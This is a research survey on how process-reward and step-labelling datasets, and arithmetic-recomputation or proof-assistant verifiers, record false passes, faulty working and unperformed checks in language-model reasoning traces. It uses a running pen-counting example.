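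log p(*j*) = log P(step *j* is wrong) + the sum of log P(step *t* is right) over all steps *t* before *j*

For case B, *j* is 2, so the expression reduces to log P(step 2 is wrong) + log P(step 1 is right). Steps 3 and 4 do not appear, so a reward model trained this way learns nothing about bad checks from this example, though it may still learn to recognise them from others.

The rule has exceptions, but they don't help an auditor much. If annotators label long paragraphs as single steps, the wrong result and its check may fall in the same step, and the label covers both without distinguishing them. An annotator may also miss the slip in step 2 and notice it only in step 3, where 4 × 24 = 86 is easier to see. The label would then mark the false pass, but only by mistake, and requiring three matching labels makes that less likely.

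Labels that stop at the first error suit the purposes these datasets were made for. Lightman and colleagues wanted a reward model that could pick the best of many solutions, and theirs picked a correct one for 78% of a representative set of test problems. Choosing between whole solutions requires knowing whether each contains a mistake, and finding the first mistake is enough to establish that. Auditing the checks in a trace also requires labels on the steps after the first error, which some newer datasets supply.

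### Checks that first-error labels do record

A check can be the first error if every step before it is right. In Case E, the model correctly finds 336 pens, then checks the result by writing 336 / 24 = 15, when the quotient is 14. An annotator following any of these rules should mark that step. Because the final answer is right, the trace belongs with the solutions that contain a wrong step but reach a right answer.

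First-error labels also capture false alarms, because a check that wrongly rejects a correct result is itself the first error if nothing before it is wrong. The data therefore covers checks that go wrong on correct results but omits those that fail on incorrect results, since labeling stops before reaching them.

The obvious place to look for faulty checks in ProcessBench is the 521 solutions that have a right final answer and a labelled error (7 + 94 + 161 + 259). The labels do not record what kind of step contains the error, so an auditor would have to use keywords or a judge model to find which errors fall inside a check. There may be few, because ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, which leaves little room for rechecking compared with the thousands of tokens that newer reasoning models write. The labels also mark only the first error, so a faulty check that follows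 an earlier slip, even a harmless one, is not labelled.

PRM800K is much larger but less suitable, because only 14.2% of its solutions end in the right answer. It is also a poor source for estimating how often checks are faulty. The researchers chose most of its solutions because a reward model had wrongly given them high scores, so the share of faulty checks may differ from the share in ordinary output.

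Human labels are also least reliable on these solutions. The κ of 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues report is for right-answer traces. They suggest that mistakes are usually fairly clear-cut when the final answer is wrong, but can be more subtle when it is right. An annotator who knows that the final answer of 336 is correct may well miss the error in 336 / 24 = 15. Checking arithmetic this simple with a calculator is more reliable than having a person label it.

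### Hard2Verify, where annotators label every step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had people judge every step, including those after the first error. They gave 80 recent problems from ten mathematical Olympiads and similar competitions to three of the strongest models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and kept 200 solutions after removing badly formatted responses. For 78.5% of these solutions, the problem is open-ended, for example because it asks for a proof, so a verifier cannot simply compare a final answer with a known one.

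The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could use official solutions, computer algebra and language models, and a typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Pandit and colleagues put every solution through three rounds of review after the first annotation instead of taking a vote.

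Under the annotation instructions, a step is correct only if its calculations are right, its conclusions follow from earlier correct steps, and the conditions of any theorem it cites hold. A step that builds on a wrong step is also wrong, even if its own logic is sound. In the example from the instructions, a model writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps are wrong. This rule is a convention that settles the ambiguity that led others to stop at the first error. It also means that a label of "incorrect" may reflect either a new mistake or an inherited one.

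The result is 1,860 labelled steps, of which 1,080 are correct and 780 incorrect. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct and 158 contain at least one wrong step. First-error labels would have recorded only 158 of the 780 wrong steps and left out the other 622, about four in five. Many of those 622 errors were presumably inherited from earlier steps, but this can't be checked with a dataset whose labels stop at the first error.

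Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers, and the table shows a selection of them. "Balanced F1" combines the two columns before it using the same formula as ProcessBench's F1. The last column shows results on the ProcessBench task of finding the first error.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
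| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers accept almost every step, so they score very well on correct steps but pass up to 90% of the wrong ones. Even GPT-5 passed 21% of the wrong steps. Good results on ProcessBench did not carry over to these problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the ranking of models is more out of date than the overall pattern.

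Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its score on every step from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the quick judgements share the same oversights. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini was worst at verifying its own solutions. One open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a general claim that Gemini had proved for only one input.

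These verdicts are a kind of false pass, but they come from outside verifiers judging finished text. The checks a model makes while reasoning may have a different false-pass rate.

Labeling every step would distinguish the two pen traces. In case B, step 3 is incorrect by these rules because it contains 4 × 24 = 86 and confirms a wrong number. In the other trace, step 3 is presumably correct because it refutes 326 instead of building on it, though the instructions don't cover a model retracting its own mistake. An "incorrect" label alone would not identify a false pass, because a step that checks nothing would also be incorrect if, for example, it priced the 326 pens at $2 each. An auditor would have to find the checks first and then read their labels.

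The larger obstacle is that the annotated text probably contains very few checks, even though Hard2Verify has the right kind of labels for studying false passes. Hard2Verify prompted the three models to return only the solution, in detailed steps, so the annotators graded polished proofs written after any rechecking the models did in their reasoning.

### How annotators would label "I checked this"

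The bare "I checked this" in case A raises a different problem, because it contains nothing to recompute. The table treats that sentence as a separate step and applies each set of rules to it twice, once after the right result and once after the wrong one. The table's entries are interpretations of the published rules, not labels that annotators gave.

| Rules | "I checked this" after 336 (right) | "I checked this" after 326 (wrong) |
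|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect, automatically |
| PRM800K | Neutral | No label |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Correct | No label |
| ProcessBench | Correct | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Correct, once the annotator has confirmed 336 | Incorrect, because 326 is |

None of these rules makes the label depend on whether the model checked anything. For Uesato and colleagues, the sentence is not a major mistake because it does not keep the model from the right answer. "I checked this" is arguably incorrect information if no check took place, but an annotator who has only the text cannot know that. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, and the calculation of 336 is valid with or without a check.

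PRM800K comes closest to a rule about verifiability. OpenAI released the instructions for both phases together with the raw labels. The second-phase instructions, as the blogger xlinker1 quotes them, allow the top rating, "Great", only for a correct step that the labeler can verify in about 30 seconds. The labeler may use a calculator, but a step that seems to need paper and pencil does not qualify. "I checked this" contains two claims, that 336 is right and that the model has tested it. The labeler can verify the first in a few seconds but cannot verify the second in any amount of time. A labeler whose job is to judge the mathematics will most likely check only the first claim, find it true, and choose neutral because the sentence does not advance the solution.

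The full check in case D, 408 − 72 = 336, would probably be neutral too, for the same reason. Lightman and colleagues combined step scores into a score for the whole solution, and got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive. Under that scoring, a check that shows its working gets the same credit as an empty claim.

Hard2Verify requires annotators to work out whether arguments it calls "hand-wavy" hold, such as a statement that a second case follows in the same way as the first. This rule protects the benchmark against false mathematics, but here it leads the annotator to do the work that the model left out, find that 336 is right, and mark the step correct. A stricter annotator might call the sentence an unfounded leap, which the same instructions treat as an error, but the previous step has already established the result, so it is hard to see what the leap would be.

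To count unperformed checks in any of these datasets, an auditor would have to ignore the labels and search the solutions for working behind each verification claim.

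## Labelling steps after the first error

Long reasoning traces often contain mistakes that are corrected before the final answer, which is right. Reward models can wrongly reject these traces. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models on solutions with correct final answers, some with no wrong steps and others with a corrected mistake. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those with a corrected mistake, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

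In 2025, three groups published schemes for labelling the steps after the first error in a long trace. All three schemes deal with reflection, which includes rethinking as well as checking.

### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., February 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the first of the three. Its 1,236 traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics (562), programming (373), natural science (154) and general reasoning (147), and average 4,418 tokens. The researchers split the traces at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. An average trace has 16 sections.

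Annotators with graduate degrees gave every section four tags. The last column of this table applies the published definitions to case B of the pen problem, assuming GPT-4 had put the whole trace into one section.

| Tag | What annotators record | Case B as one section |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy shift | Whether the section tries a new method, and where | No |
| Usefulness | Whether the section can help lead to the right answer | Probably not |
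| Correctness | Whether it contains an error, with the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction | Error at step 2: 14 × 24 is 336 |
| Reflection | Whether it contains reflection, where this begins and whether it is correct | Begins at step 3, not correct |

These tags come closer to recording a false pass than first-error labels do. They mark an error at step 2 and a failed reflection at step 3. But none records the check's verdict, so a check that rejected 326 and replaced it with 346 would get the same tags. Within each section, annotators still mark only the first wrong step, so the arithmetic error in the check (4 × 24 = 86) has no label.

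Three annotators worked on each trace, two reviewers checked the results, and five more people made spot checks. This cost about $15 per trace. He et al. measured consistency on overlapping parts of the data but did not publish the rate.

### Why 67.8% is not a rate of false checks

The best-known finding from DeltaBench is that about 67.8% of reflections were useless. DeltaBench counts a reflection as effective if it leads to the right answer, so this figure does not mean that two in three checks were false.

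Suppose the model in case B also rechecks its subtraction, writes 17 − 3 = 14 and rightly confirms that 14 boxes remain. This check is a correct pass, but it is useless by the definition because the trace still ends at the wrong answer, 326 pens. A reflection that doubts 326 and then drops the matter is also useless, although it doesn't pass any step. Conversely, the check in case E wrongly gives 336 / 24 as 15, but an annotator might well call it effective because the trace ends in the right answer.

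The choice of traces also affects the figure. Before annotation, He and colleagues used judge models, rules and program tests to select traces that probably contained errors. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, on a literal reading none of its reflections led to the right answer. The paper's analysis of reflection covers questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly, but the proportion isn't given, so it is hard to tell how much the selection raised the figure.

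He et al. also report that 30–40% of reflections were valid, depending on the model, with DeepSeek-R1 the highest. The charts behind this range sort traces by how many effective reflections each contains, so the range may describe traces rather than reflections. Either way, most reflection in these traces did not fix them. The useless 67.8% presumably includes many false passes and an unknown number of sound checks.

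### Reflection errors and critic scores

DeltaBench also sorts errors into eight categories and 23 types. One type, "reflection error", is grouped with overlooked edge cases under completeness errors and defined as insufficient analysis of a solution's validity or limitations. This definition describes incomplete checks more than false ones, although the name sounds like a label for false checks.

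The taxonomy sorts mistakes by what went wrong, and a check can go wrong in most of the ways other reasoning can. The false pass in case B would fit better under numerical errors, and the one in case C under misunderstanding the problem. A bare "I checked this" might count as a hallucination, which the taxonomy defines as false or unsupported information. Counting reflection errors would therefore miss most of the false checks in the pen example.

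He and colleagues then asked models to find every erroneous section. They scored the answers by standard F1, so the scores are not comparable with those on ProcessBench. GPT-4-turbo did best, at 40.8%. On average it found 57% of a trace's erroneous sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were erroneous. The best process reward model scored 29.2% and DeepSeek-R1 28.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

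These models are all old now, and their scores are of historical interest. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 is still suggestive, because a model that checks its work partway through a trace is also judging its own text. However, R1 was judging finished traces here.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, object that DeltaBench labels only whole sections and omits some errors that the model later corrected. If so, it also omits some evidence of checks that worked. They relabelled 13 DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence, but had annotators judge only the 1,171 of 2,030 sentences they treated as verifiable. Their example of a non-verifiable sentence is "This seems reasonable", which in many traces is the verdict of a check. The sentence-level labels therefore probably omit many such verdicts.

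### Error propagation and error cessation

Anyone who labels the steps after an error has to decide how to treat correct reasoning from a wrong result. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the choice by discarding everything after the first wrong step. Yang and colleagues keep the later steps and score each one 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) by two rules:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is wrong.
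- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the earlier error, or starts afresh without making an error, is right.

A step that contains its own mistake is wrong regardless of the steps before it. Yang and colleagues prompted a judge model with the rules and the correct answer, and collected 1.7 million labels. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of the scores from OpenAI's o1, but they could see its reasons while deciding.

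Under these rules, the four steps of case B score 1, 0, 0, 0. The trace that makes the same mistake and catches it scores 1, 0, 1, 1. This improves on first-error labels, which are identical for the two traces. But in case B the false pass at step 3 gets the same score as step 4, which only states the total. The labels don't show that the model had a chance to catch its mistake at step 3 and missed it.

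Yang and colleagues show a trace in which this happens twice. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. The first four steps are correct.

| Step | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works out Briana's speed as 4 / 2.5 = 0.625 (it is 1.6) | 0 |
| 6 | Ranks the runners and puts Carla second | 0 |
| 7 | Says it will double-check, lists the same speeds again and keeps Carla second | 0 |
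| 8 | Rechecks every speed, writes 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 for Briana and declares the calculations correct | 0 |
| 9 | Asks once more whether the calculation is right, finds 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 and puts Briana second | 1 |
| 10 | Lists the speeds again and confirms Briana | 1 |

Steps 7 and 8 are false passes, and the model detects the error in step 9. o1 gives almost the same reason for its score at step 7 as at step 6, that the ranking rests on the wrong result from step 5. It treats the double-check as another ranking. The model rechecked five speeds in step 8, and four were right, so the step contains four correct passes and one false pass, a mix that its score doesn't reflect.

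A sound check can also score 0. Under the prompt, a step after an error scores 0 unless it offers a new idea or a proper correction. Rechecking 17 − 3 = 14 after the slip in case B does neither, so a judge that followed the wording closely would mark a correct check as wrong. The rule in the paper's main text is narrower, since a step must also build on the error to score 0.

Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using two marks. Their software colours a step by whether the step itself is wrong, and outlines it in red if it depends on an erroneous premise. In case B, step 3 would be coloured as wrong, and step 4 could be coloured as right but outlined. However, when their automatic detector misjudged an early step, it often flagged the steps that depended on it too, and these inherited labels accounted for about 44% of its false positives.

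Labels on steps after the first error helped only a little in choosing between answers. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on full traces and another on the same traces cut off at the first error. When each picked the best of 64 answers to MATH500 problems, the first model was right 79.2% of the time and the second 78.0%. The difference disappeared when the second model was trained on enough extra solutions to equalise the number of labels. On AIME 2024, the model trained on full traces still did better, 23.3% against 16.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30. These results cover only the ranking of solutions, so they don't show whether the labels are useful for an audit.

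### Reflection quality in THINK-Bench

In *THINK-Bench*, Li, Chang and Wu (2025) score the reflections themselves. They gave eleven models 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then listed up to 30 reflections from each trace and judged each one against the key steps of a correct solution. A reflection is valid if it correctly identifies an earlier error or confirms an earlier conclusion with new insight. Reflection quality is the share of valid reflections.

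An invalid reflection goes into one of four categories, which only partly match the kinds of false check.

| Category | Definition in the prompt | Kinds of false check it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Restates earlier content or method without new insight | None if the result is right and the working sound; a false pass if the result is wrong; an unperformed check if there is no working |
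| Wrong conclusion | Reaches a conclusion that disagrees with the known solution | False passes and false alarms |
| Incompleteness | Proposes a new analysis but does not carry it out | An unperformed check if the model then claims success; otherwise a check with no verdict |
| Other | Any other error | Possibly faulty checks with the right verdict |

Case D is valid because subtracting the returned pens from the total is a new way to reach 336. Multiplying 14 by 24 again would be just as correct, but it would count as repetition. Case E might be labelled valid, since its conclusion is right and a judge that looks mainly at conclusions could overlook the bad division. Only "wrong conclusion" comes close to being a category for false verdicts, and it doesn't separate false passes from false alarms.

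Quality ranged from 61.9% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 92.2% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 90.9%. Every model scored highest in mathematics and lower on difficult questions than on simple ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.5% overall, but 93.0% on simple questions and 90.3% on difficult ones. Four other models also have an overall score below both of their partial scores. An ordinary average over the same traces cannot be lower than both partial scores, so Li and colleagues probably treated some traces differently when calculating the two sets of scores, perhaps those with no reflections. Claude also judged its own traces, which they acknowledge may bias the results.

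They report only the total share of invalid reflections for each model, not a breakdown by category, so the share of wrong conclusions is unknown. It can't exceed the total, because a false pass or false alarm disagrees with the known solution and the judge should have called it invalid. If the judge's labels are right, false verdicts made up at most 8% of the reflections of Qwen3-235B-A22B, 9% of those of DeepSeek-R1 and 38% of those of the small distilled model.

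These are shares of all reflections. DeepSeek-R1 answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, so most of its reflections presumably concerned results that were already right. It could therefore pass half of its wrong results and stay within the 9% ceiling, just as the strong solver in the earlier example had few false passes among all its checks.

THINK-Bench found that about 9% of DeepSeek-R1's reflections were invalid, while DeltaBench found that even the best model's reflections were mostly ineffective. But DeltaBench selected traces that had probably failed, judged reflections by whether they led to the right answer, and used human annotators. THINK-Bench used traces that had mostly succeeded, counted any confirmation with a new insight as valid, and used a judge model. Neither study measured the rate of false checks, so neither result is a better estimate of it.

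### The fields a label would need

Some newer schemes have parts of what an auditor needs. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), annotators divide each step into a premise and a conclusion. A wrong premise with a wrong conclusion is a "compounded failure", and a wrong premise with a right conclusion is "fortuitous correctness". This separates case B from case E, which has a right verdict but bad working. But an ordinary calculation that uses the wrong 326 would also be a compounded failure, so annotators still have to record which steps are checks.

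*CodeTracer* (2026) has an error type for agents that misinterpret a verification. But annotators assign a type only to the earliest decision that triggers a failure, so they don't assign one when an agent misreads a test and lets an earlier bug through.

A label needs the result being checked, whether that result is true, and the verdict to record a false pass directly. Two more fields, the working and what the model does next, cover the other kinds of false check and show whether the model repaired an error it detected. The table gives all five fields for case B and for three steps of the running problem.

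| Field | Case B, step 3 | Runners, step 7 | Runners, step 8 | Runners, step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result tested | 14 × 24 = 326 | Carla is second | Briana's speed is 0.625 | Briana's speed is 0.625 |
| Truth | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Verdict | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Working | Takes 4 × 24 as 86 | Compares the old speeds, recomputes none | Divides time by distance | 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, sound |
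| What follows | Keeps 326 | Keeps Carla | Keeps 0.625 | Replaces it with 1.6 |
| Label | False pass, faulty check | False pass | False pass | Detected error |

The label in the last row follows from the fields above it, so annotators never have to decide whether something is a false pass. Each record covers one result, so step 8 of the running problem would need a record for each of the five speeds, and another for the order of the runners if the auditor counts that as a separate result. The verdict field also needs a value for checks that end without a verdict.

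The working field needs a value for "none" to cover claims like the earlier "I checked this", which comes with no working. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a recent first-error dataset, counts a false claim about the trace's own earlier reasoning as an error, so this sentence could be an error even though it follows the correct answer, 336. "None in the trace" is a safer value, since an annotator cannot establish from the text alone that no check took place.

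Annotators may disagree more about some of these fields than about where an error is. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled failed agent runs, marking the critical wrong step and which of five phases of work, including verification, it belonged to. On a set of software tasks, their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.67 for the step and only 0.42 for the phase. Annotators will probably still have to judge by reading whether a passage is a check and which result it tests. When the result is a number, a program can often recompute the result to fill in the truth field and recompute the working to test it.

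## Recomputing stated arithmetic and claimed results

A program can settle some questions that annotators would otherwise have to judge by reading, such as whether the division in case E is right. The division is easy to do, but it is harder to find the line, work out what its numbers stand for, and connect the result to the check that used it.

### The procedure

1. Extract every equation and every stated result from the trace, with its position.
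2. Resolve names and references, so that "the total" becomes the number the trace last gave for it.
3. Evaluate the left side of each equation with a calculator, an algebra system or a short program.
4. Compare the value with the one the trace states, within a tolerance.
5. Attach the outcome (holds, fails, or nothing to evaluate) to the check that contains the equation or relies on it.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) filters training data by recomputing stated arithmetic. The filter searches a model's solutions to GSM8K problems for text of the form "A op B = C", where op is one of the four basic operations. It evaluates the left side with SymPy, an algebra library, and accepts the equation if the two sides differ by less than 0.000001. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) does much the same with a regular expression (a pattern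 for matching text) on traces that answer questions about dates and durations.

This table shows the procedure applied to the five cases of the pen problem, assuming the model wrote out its products.

| Case | Stated result | Equations in the check | What recomputation finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 × 24 = 326 fails | None | Wrong result, nothing to evaluate in the check |
| B | 14 × 24 = 326 fails | 10 × 24 = 240 holds, 4 × 24 = 86 fails, 240 + 86 = 326 holds | Wrong result, faulty working |
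| C | 17 × 24 = 408 holds | 340 + 68 = 408 holds | No error |
| D | 14 × 24 = 336 holds | 408 − 72 = 336 holds | No error |
| E | 14 × 24 = 336 holds | 336 / 24 = 15 fails | Right result, faulty working |

The procedure correctly flags the checks in B and E and correctly clears the one in D. It also clears the one in C, which is a false pass. In A, "I checked this" contains no arithmetic to recompute, but the multiplication before it is wrong, which is enough to show that the sentence endorses a wrong result. If the model had written only "the shop keeps 326 pens", the program would have found nothing to evaluate.

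The outcome "nothing to evaluate" needs its own label. Zhang's filter gives a solution with no extractable equation a score of 100%, which Zhang calls a vacuous pass. In the first round of training, about 22% of the solutions with correct answers passed this way. Broadening the patterns to cover dollar amounts, percentages and equality expressed in words yielded about 15% more equations. Vacuous passes do limited harm in a training filter, but an audit that allowed them would count every bare "I checked this" as a sound check.

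Zhang's filter also accepts a solution if at least 80% of its equations hold. Case E fails because only two of its three equations hold. With two more correct equations, it would have four out of five and pass despite the incorrect division. An audit should record the outcome of each equation separately.

The last step of the procedure, attaching outcomes to checks, requires knowing which earlier steps a passage relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, prompted models to list the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in solutions to GSM8K problems and 90% in solutions to the harder MATH problems. Of the premises it listed, 86% were correct for GSM8K and 69% for MATH. Newer models presumably do better.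 Missing a premise is more harmful than listing an extra one, because a step can't be verified without all its premises.

Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an accumulation error if it is correct in itself but has a wrong premise. This rule could mislabel a successful check. The sentence "240 + 96 = 336, so 326 is wrong" mentions the wrong number, and if the model lists the earlier multiplication as a premise, the check is labeled an accumulation error. Using separate fields for the result being tested and the working avoids this.

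### How recomputation goes wrong

Rounding causes the most predictable false alarms. A model that writes 326 / 14 = 23.29 has rounded correctly, but the exact value is 23.2857..., so a tolerance of 0.000001 rejects the result. A loose tolerance is worse, because at 5% a program would wrongly accept 14 × 24 = 326. It seems better to allow an error of half a unit in the last printed digit, which is 0.005 for 23.29 and 0.5 for a whole number. The program still has to treat results that should be exact differently from rounded ones.

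Units and conventions can make a true equation look false. A trace may contain 11:30 + 45 = 12:15, or 2 dozen = 24. In iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems, all arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so 21 + 18 = 16 is correct, but a checker that uses ordinary arithmetic would flag it.

Extraction can go wrong even on plain arithmetic. In 3 + 14 × 24 = 339, a pattern that matches only the last two numbers before the equals sign extracts 14 × 24 = 339, and the program reports an error in a true equation. Implicit quantities are even harder to extract. "Doubling that gives 672" contains one number and no equation, and the program must work out that "that" refers to 336.

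Zhang's filter also tracks named values across steps. It reports an inconsistency if a value changes by more than half between two mentions more than two steps apart. The rule is meant to catch numbers a model has made up, and it may suit short solutions. In a long trace, it would penalise corrections. For example, a model that writes "total = 150", rechecks it some steps later and corrects it to "total = 336" would trigger the rule.

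Zhang estimates false rejections at 1.8% to 3.5%, depending on how the model was trained, from a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions with right answers. These percentages aren't whole numbers, so they can't be simple shares of the 100 audited solutions, but they may be shares of all solutions with right answers. The arithmetic test rejected between 9% and 21% of those, so if all the false rejections came from that test, between a sixth and a fifth of its rejections were wrong, which is too many to treat a single flag as proof of a faulty check.

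The filter's main result needs similar care. It rejected about 34% of solutions with right answers, and Zhang describes the rejected solutions as lucky guesses with flawed reasoning. Only about 16% failed the arithmetic test. The other rejected solutions failed the rule about named values or a set of simple constraints, for example that a count of people can't be negative.

### Right arithmetic on the wrong quantity

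Recomputation misses the mistake in Case C because it takes the expression from the trace. The model's original calculation, the check under audit and the calculator all evaluate 17 × 24, so they agree on 408. Catching the mistake requires a calculation that starts from the question.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this matters in iGSM, where the program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on problems with correct traces, then checked whether every generated trace defined each name before using it, used exactly the prescribed inputs in each definition, got the arithmetic right, and ended with the requested quantity.

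One of their examples shows why the second test is needed. A problem defines the number of organs in a manatee as Q + w, and another quantity, A, happens to equal Q (both are 21). A trace that computes A + w gets the right number but uses the wrong quantity, and recomputing the sum would not reveal the error.

On problems no harder than those in training, nearly all answers were right and nearly all traces valid. On the hardest problems, 58% of answers were right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed all syntax and arithmetic tests and failed only on the dependencies. Recomputing the arithmetic on these problems would therefore have missed the flaw in the trace for roughly one in six right answers. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the rate for a large model on ordinary questions could be quite different. The tests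 also compare the inputs of each step but not the operation, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can still count as valid.

### VeryTrace

Ordinary questions don't come with a record of their dependencies, so *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to reconstruct one and a program to do the calculations. The first model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. If it also saw the trace, it might leave out a condition that the trace violates. The second model uses the question, the list and the trace to rewrite the trace as a series of typed steps.

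| Type | What the step contains | Who tests it | Example from case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | A premise from the question | A judge model | The shop orders 17 boxes |
| COMPUTE | A formula and the value the trace claims for it | A program | pens = 14 * 24, claimed value 326 |
| DEDUCE | A conclusion, its premises and a rule of inference | A judge model | The check gives the same total, so 326 is right |
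| CONCLUDE | The final answer | A judge model | The shop keeps 326 pens |

For a COMPUTE step, the program evaluates the formula with the values established so far and compares the result with the claimed value. It also checks that each step refers only to earlier ones, and it tests any constraint that the first model expressed as a formula. If any check fails, the whole trace fails, and the verifier reports where the failure occurred.

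The program's share of the work depends on the subject. On AIME 2025 problems, it handled 81% of the computation tests and 11% of the constraints. On stories about family relationships, it handled 3% and 1%, and judge models did nearly all the checking. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program with judge models throughout, accuracy after repairs fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME (two problems out of 30) and from 82% to 77% on 100 large planning tasks.

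They also tested the verifier alone on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. It accepted 9.7% of the solutions it should have rejected and rejected 11.4% of those it should have accepted. These rates appear to count whole solutions. Zhong and colleagues call the test small and don't give its size, but the figures fit the full set of 400 solutions, 207 with errors and 193 without. Accepting 20 of the 207 and rejecting 22 of the 193 would reproduce all nine published metrics to the last digit. The test doesn't show whether the verifier found the right step in the solutions it rejected.

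These rates come from short solutions to grade-school problems, and they would probably be worse on long reasoning traces. One failed step rejects the whole trace, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound trace grows with the number of steps. If each step independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the verifier would wrongly reject 11% of sound six-step solutions, which is close to the measured rate, and 87% of sound 100-step traces. For an audit, the verdict on each step is more useful than the verdict on the whole trace.

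VeryTrace might catch case C. The first model should list the three returned boxes and give the goal as the number of pens kept, and the model that judges the conclusion could then detect that 408 does not account for the return. But although the system looks formal, this check still has the error rate of a judge model.

The translation is the weak point for auditing checks. The second model has instructions to supply a formula with every COMPUTE step and to prefer formulas where it can. It might therefore translate "I checked this" as pens = 14 * 24. The program would correctly report that the value isn't 326, but the audit would then record a faulty check when no check was performed. The model could also correct an error as it copies, without flagging the change. Zhong and colleagues had a model rate the faithfulness of translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where the verifier's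 decision was correct and 7.55 where it was wrong, so the rating is not much help in finding bad translations.

### Labels from a proof assistant

Many checks concern claims that no calculator can evaluate, such as a statement about all natural numbers. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant like Coq in the earlier terminal-agent example, to label proofs written in ordinary English.

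A Claude model received a theorem and wrote a proof in numbered steps, each an English sentence paired with Lean code meant to carry it out. The model got no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stayed in. Lean then compiled the code, and the first line to fail identified the sentence paired with it. A second model call used the error message to decide whether the fault was in the mathematics or only in the formal syntax, with one attempt to repair the syntax. Every sentence before the first failure counts as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. The resulting corpus has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps, with no human annotation.

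The rule for later sentences is the one Uesato and colleagues used, so a check that catches the first error is again "incorrect" automatically.

The "correct" label is also more reliable than the "incorrect" one. In an audit of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 that Lean and the second model had found correct, and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A second audit sorted failing steps by the kind of failure. Where the apparent cause was something like a misapplied lemma or a failed automatic tactic, Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed those proofs. They kept the failures classed as mathematical, although Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes. They accept that most of the steps judged sound are correct and that their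 Lean code failed for formal reasons. A translated step that fails in Lean should therefore be checked again, though a pass is strong evidence that a step is right.

LeanPRM-Bench is a held-out set of 200 of these proofs, half of them correct. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. In the first run of each model, all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their mistakes were independent, four models with these accuracies would all fail on fewer than one proof in 200 on average. Either the models share a weakness or they interpret some proofs differently from how the benchmark labels them.

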